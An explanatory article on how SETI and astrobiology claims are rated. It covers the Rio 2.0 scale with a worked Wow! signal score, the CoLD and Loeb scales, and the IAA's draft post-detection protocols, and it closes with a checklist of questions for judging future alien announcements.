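Researchers have devised several scales for reporting such claims, and the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA) has principles for handling them. The table shows how far an observation could get if its only strength were the lack of a known cause.

| Standard | What it measures | How far an unexplained observation can get |
|---|---|---|
| Rio scale 2.0 | Importance of a possible signal, multiplied by its credibility | 0.32 out of 10 |
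| CoLD scale | Progress towards confirming a claim of life | Level 4 of 7, if life could have produced it there |
| Loeb scale | How unlike ordinary comets and asteroids an interstellar object is | At least Level 4 of 10 |
| IAA principles | Nothing; they are rules of conduct | No score |

Iván Almár and Jill Tarter presented the first Rio scale in Rio de Janeiro in 2000, and the IAA's SETI committee adopted it, according to *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (2018). In the version that followed, the lowest credibility above zero was 0.2, so the scale tended to overrate weak signals. Forgan, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rio 2.0*, replaced it with a questionnaire. The score is

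R = Q × δ

Q, from 0 to 10, is how much the discovery would matter if it were real. It depends on how far away the senders are, whether we could communicate with them, and whether they know about us. δ is the credibility of the claim, which comes from three scores of up to 10 points each. A is for whether the phenomenon is real and repeatable, B is for whether the instrument could have caused it, and C is for whether nature or humans could have. Then

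J = A + B + C − 20

δ = 10^((J − 10)/2)

Two points therefore change the credibility tenfold. Here is a generous score for the Wow! signal:

- A = 7, because something almost certainly happened, but only once
- B = 10, if experts see less than a 10 per cent chance of an instrument fault
- C = 7, if it is not a hoax and no known cause fits
- Q = 1, because nobody knows the distance and nobody is communicating, but the senders might know about us

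J is 7 + 10 + 7 − 20 = 4, so δ is 10⁻³ and R is 0.001. If experts think a rare hydrogen flare could explain the signal, C falls to 4 and δ to about 0.00003. Forgan and colleagues recommend no press interest when J is 4 or less.

The Rio scale's C score limits how much an unexplained observation can count as evidence of aliens. An observation that fits no known cause gets at most 7 points for C, because an unknown cause could still be responsible. Even with perfect scores for A and B, J is then 7 and δ is about 0.03, so R is at most 0.32. This δ of 3 per cent is a convention, and for a poorly understood kind of object the real chance of aliens could be far lower. A higher C score requires either expert agreement that only alien technology makes sense or a signal that contains a message. Expert agreement could still be wrong, since experts could mistake "every cause we know of" for "every cause".

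Forgan and colleagues also subtract a point when the people claiming a discovery had predicted it. Scientists usually give credit for a successful prediction, but people who have predicted aliens may be too ready to see them. The University of St Andrews reported in *How can you tell if that ET story is real?* that the team had submitted the new scale to the IAA's SETI committee for ratification.

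The CoLD scale, short for "Confidence of Life Detection", is for claims of life of any kind. James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and colleagues proposed it in *Nature* in 2021. Its seven levels are:

1. Someone detects a signal that life is known to produce.
2. Researchers rule out contamination.
3. They show that life could produce the signal in that environment.
4. They show that all the known non-biological sources are implausible there.
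5. They find a second, independent sign of life.
6. New observations rule out the alternatives that others proposed after the announcement.
7. Follow-up observations confirm something that the researchers predicted life would do there.

The bands William Sinton found in the spectrum of Mars would have failed at Level 2 because they came from the Earth's atmosphere. Argument by elimination can take a claim only to Level 4. Level 6 gives other scientists time to think of new alternatives, and Level 7 requires a prediction that could fail. The scale sets no waiting time for Level 6, and Vickers and colleagues argue that the time needed depends on how thoroughly people have looked for alternatives.

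*The Loeb Scale* borrows its 0-to-10 range from the Torino scale, which rates the danger of asteroid impacts. Level 0 is an ordinary natural object, and Levels 8 to 10 are for confirmed artifacts that might endanger humanity. *Quantitative Mapping of the Loeb Scale* (2025) converts an object's measured anomalies into a score on this range. Trivedi and Loeb (2025), in *Evolving the Loeb Scale*, let the score change as the object moves through the Solar System. They expect the new Rubin Observatory to multiply discoveries of interstellar objects by ten to a hundred, so astronomers will need a way to choose which ones to study closely.

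The scale is reasonable for that purpose, but it is a weak measure of evidence for technology because an unfamiliar kind of comet also has anomalies. 'Oumuamua received a 4, and so did 3I/ATLAS, which turned out to be a comet. More discoveries will also bring more outliers, so an object that looks remarkable when only three are known may look ordinary when a hundred are.

The IAA's SETI committee agreed on principles for handling a detection in 1989 and replaced them in 2010. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft revision dated 25 September 2025. The committee planned to vote on it by the end of that year and present the final version at a congress in Türkiye in 2026. The 2010 version applies until the committee adopts a replacement.

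Under the draft, discoverers should try to verify a candidate with several facilities, more than one organisation, and different instruments and methods. They don't have to disclose their checks before confirming a discovery, but if a candidate they have already reported turns out not to be extraterrestrial, they should say so promptly. Once they confirm a discovery, they should tell the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations, and publish the data in a peer-reviewed report. They should keep the data in at least two places, and nobody should reply until international consultations have taken place.

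These rules would have helped in several of the past cases, because sharing data lets critics look for mistakes. But the draft does not specify what evidence is enough. It relies on the investigators to agree and the discoverers to judge, and they could all overlook the same natural cause. The draft does allow for follow-up work that never reaches a definite answer.

### Questions for the next announcement

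The following questions cover the main mistakes in past claims. A candidate that does badly on some of them may still be worth another look.

1. Is the claim that nobody can explain the observation, or that there is evidence of technology? Treating the first as the second is the aliens-of-the-gaps mistake.
2. Has more than one instrument recorded it? The canals of Mars came from the eyes of the people drawing them.
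3. Did the checks for human sources stand a good chance of finding one? The first oven test at Parkes produced no perytons because the team let the ovens finish their cycles.
4. How many objects or signals did the researchers search? A large survey always contains outliers, and BLC1 was the oddest of about 4 million tones.
5. Did anyone name the strange feature in advance? Loeb's one-in-a-trillion figure for 'Oumuamua used features that he chose after seeing them.
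6. Would the opposite result have counted against aliens? Supporters of an alien 3I/ATLAS could have used an orbit in either direction.
7. How probable is the observation if aliens were responsible? If nobody has tried to answer, there is no comparison, only a list of problems with the natural explanations.
8. How well do scientists understand this kind of object? They know a lot about narrow radio lines and much less about small bodies from other stars, where an unconceived alternative is more likely.
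9. Are the separate pieces of evidence really independent? A steady spin and a smooth path can have the same cause, and so can seven results from one faulty receiver.
10. What did the researchers themselves conclude? The team that found the K2-155 tone had called it a low-priority candidate months before the headlines.
11. Could any evidence change the sceptics' minds? If not, they are giving aliens a prior probability of zero, and their rejection says nothing about this particular case.
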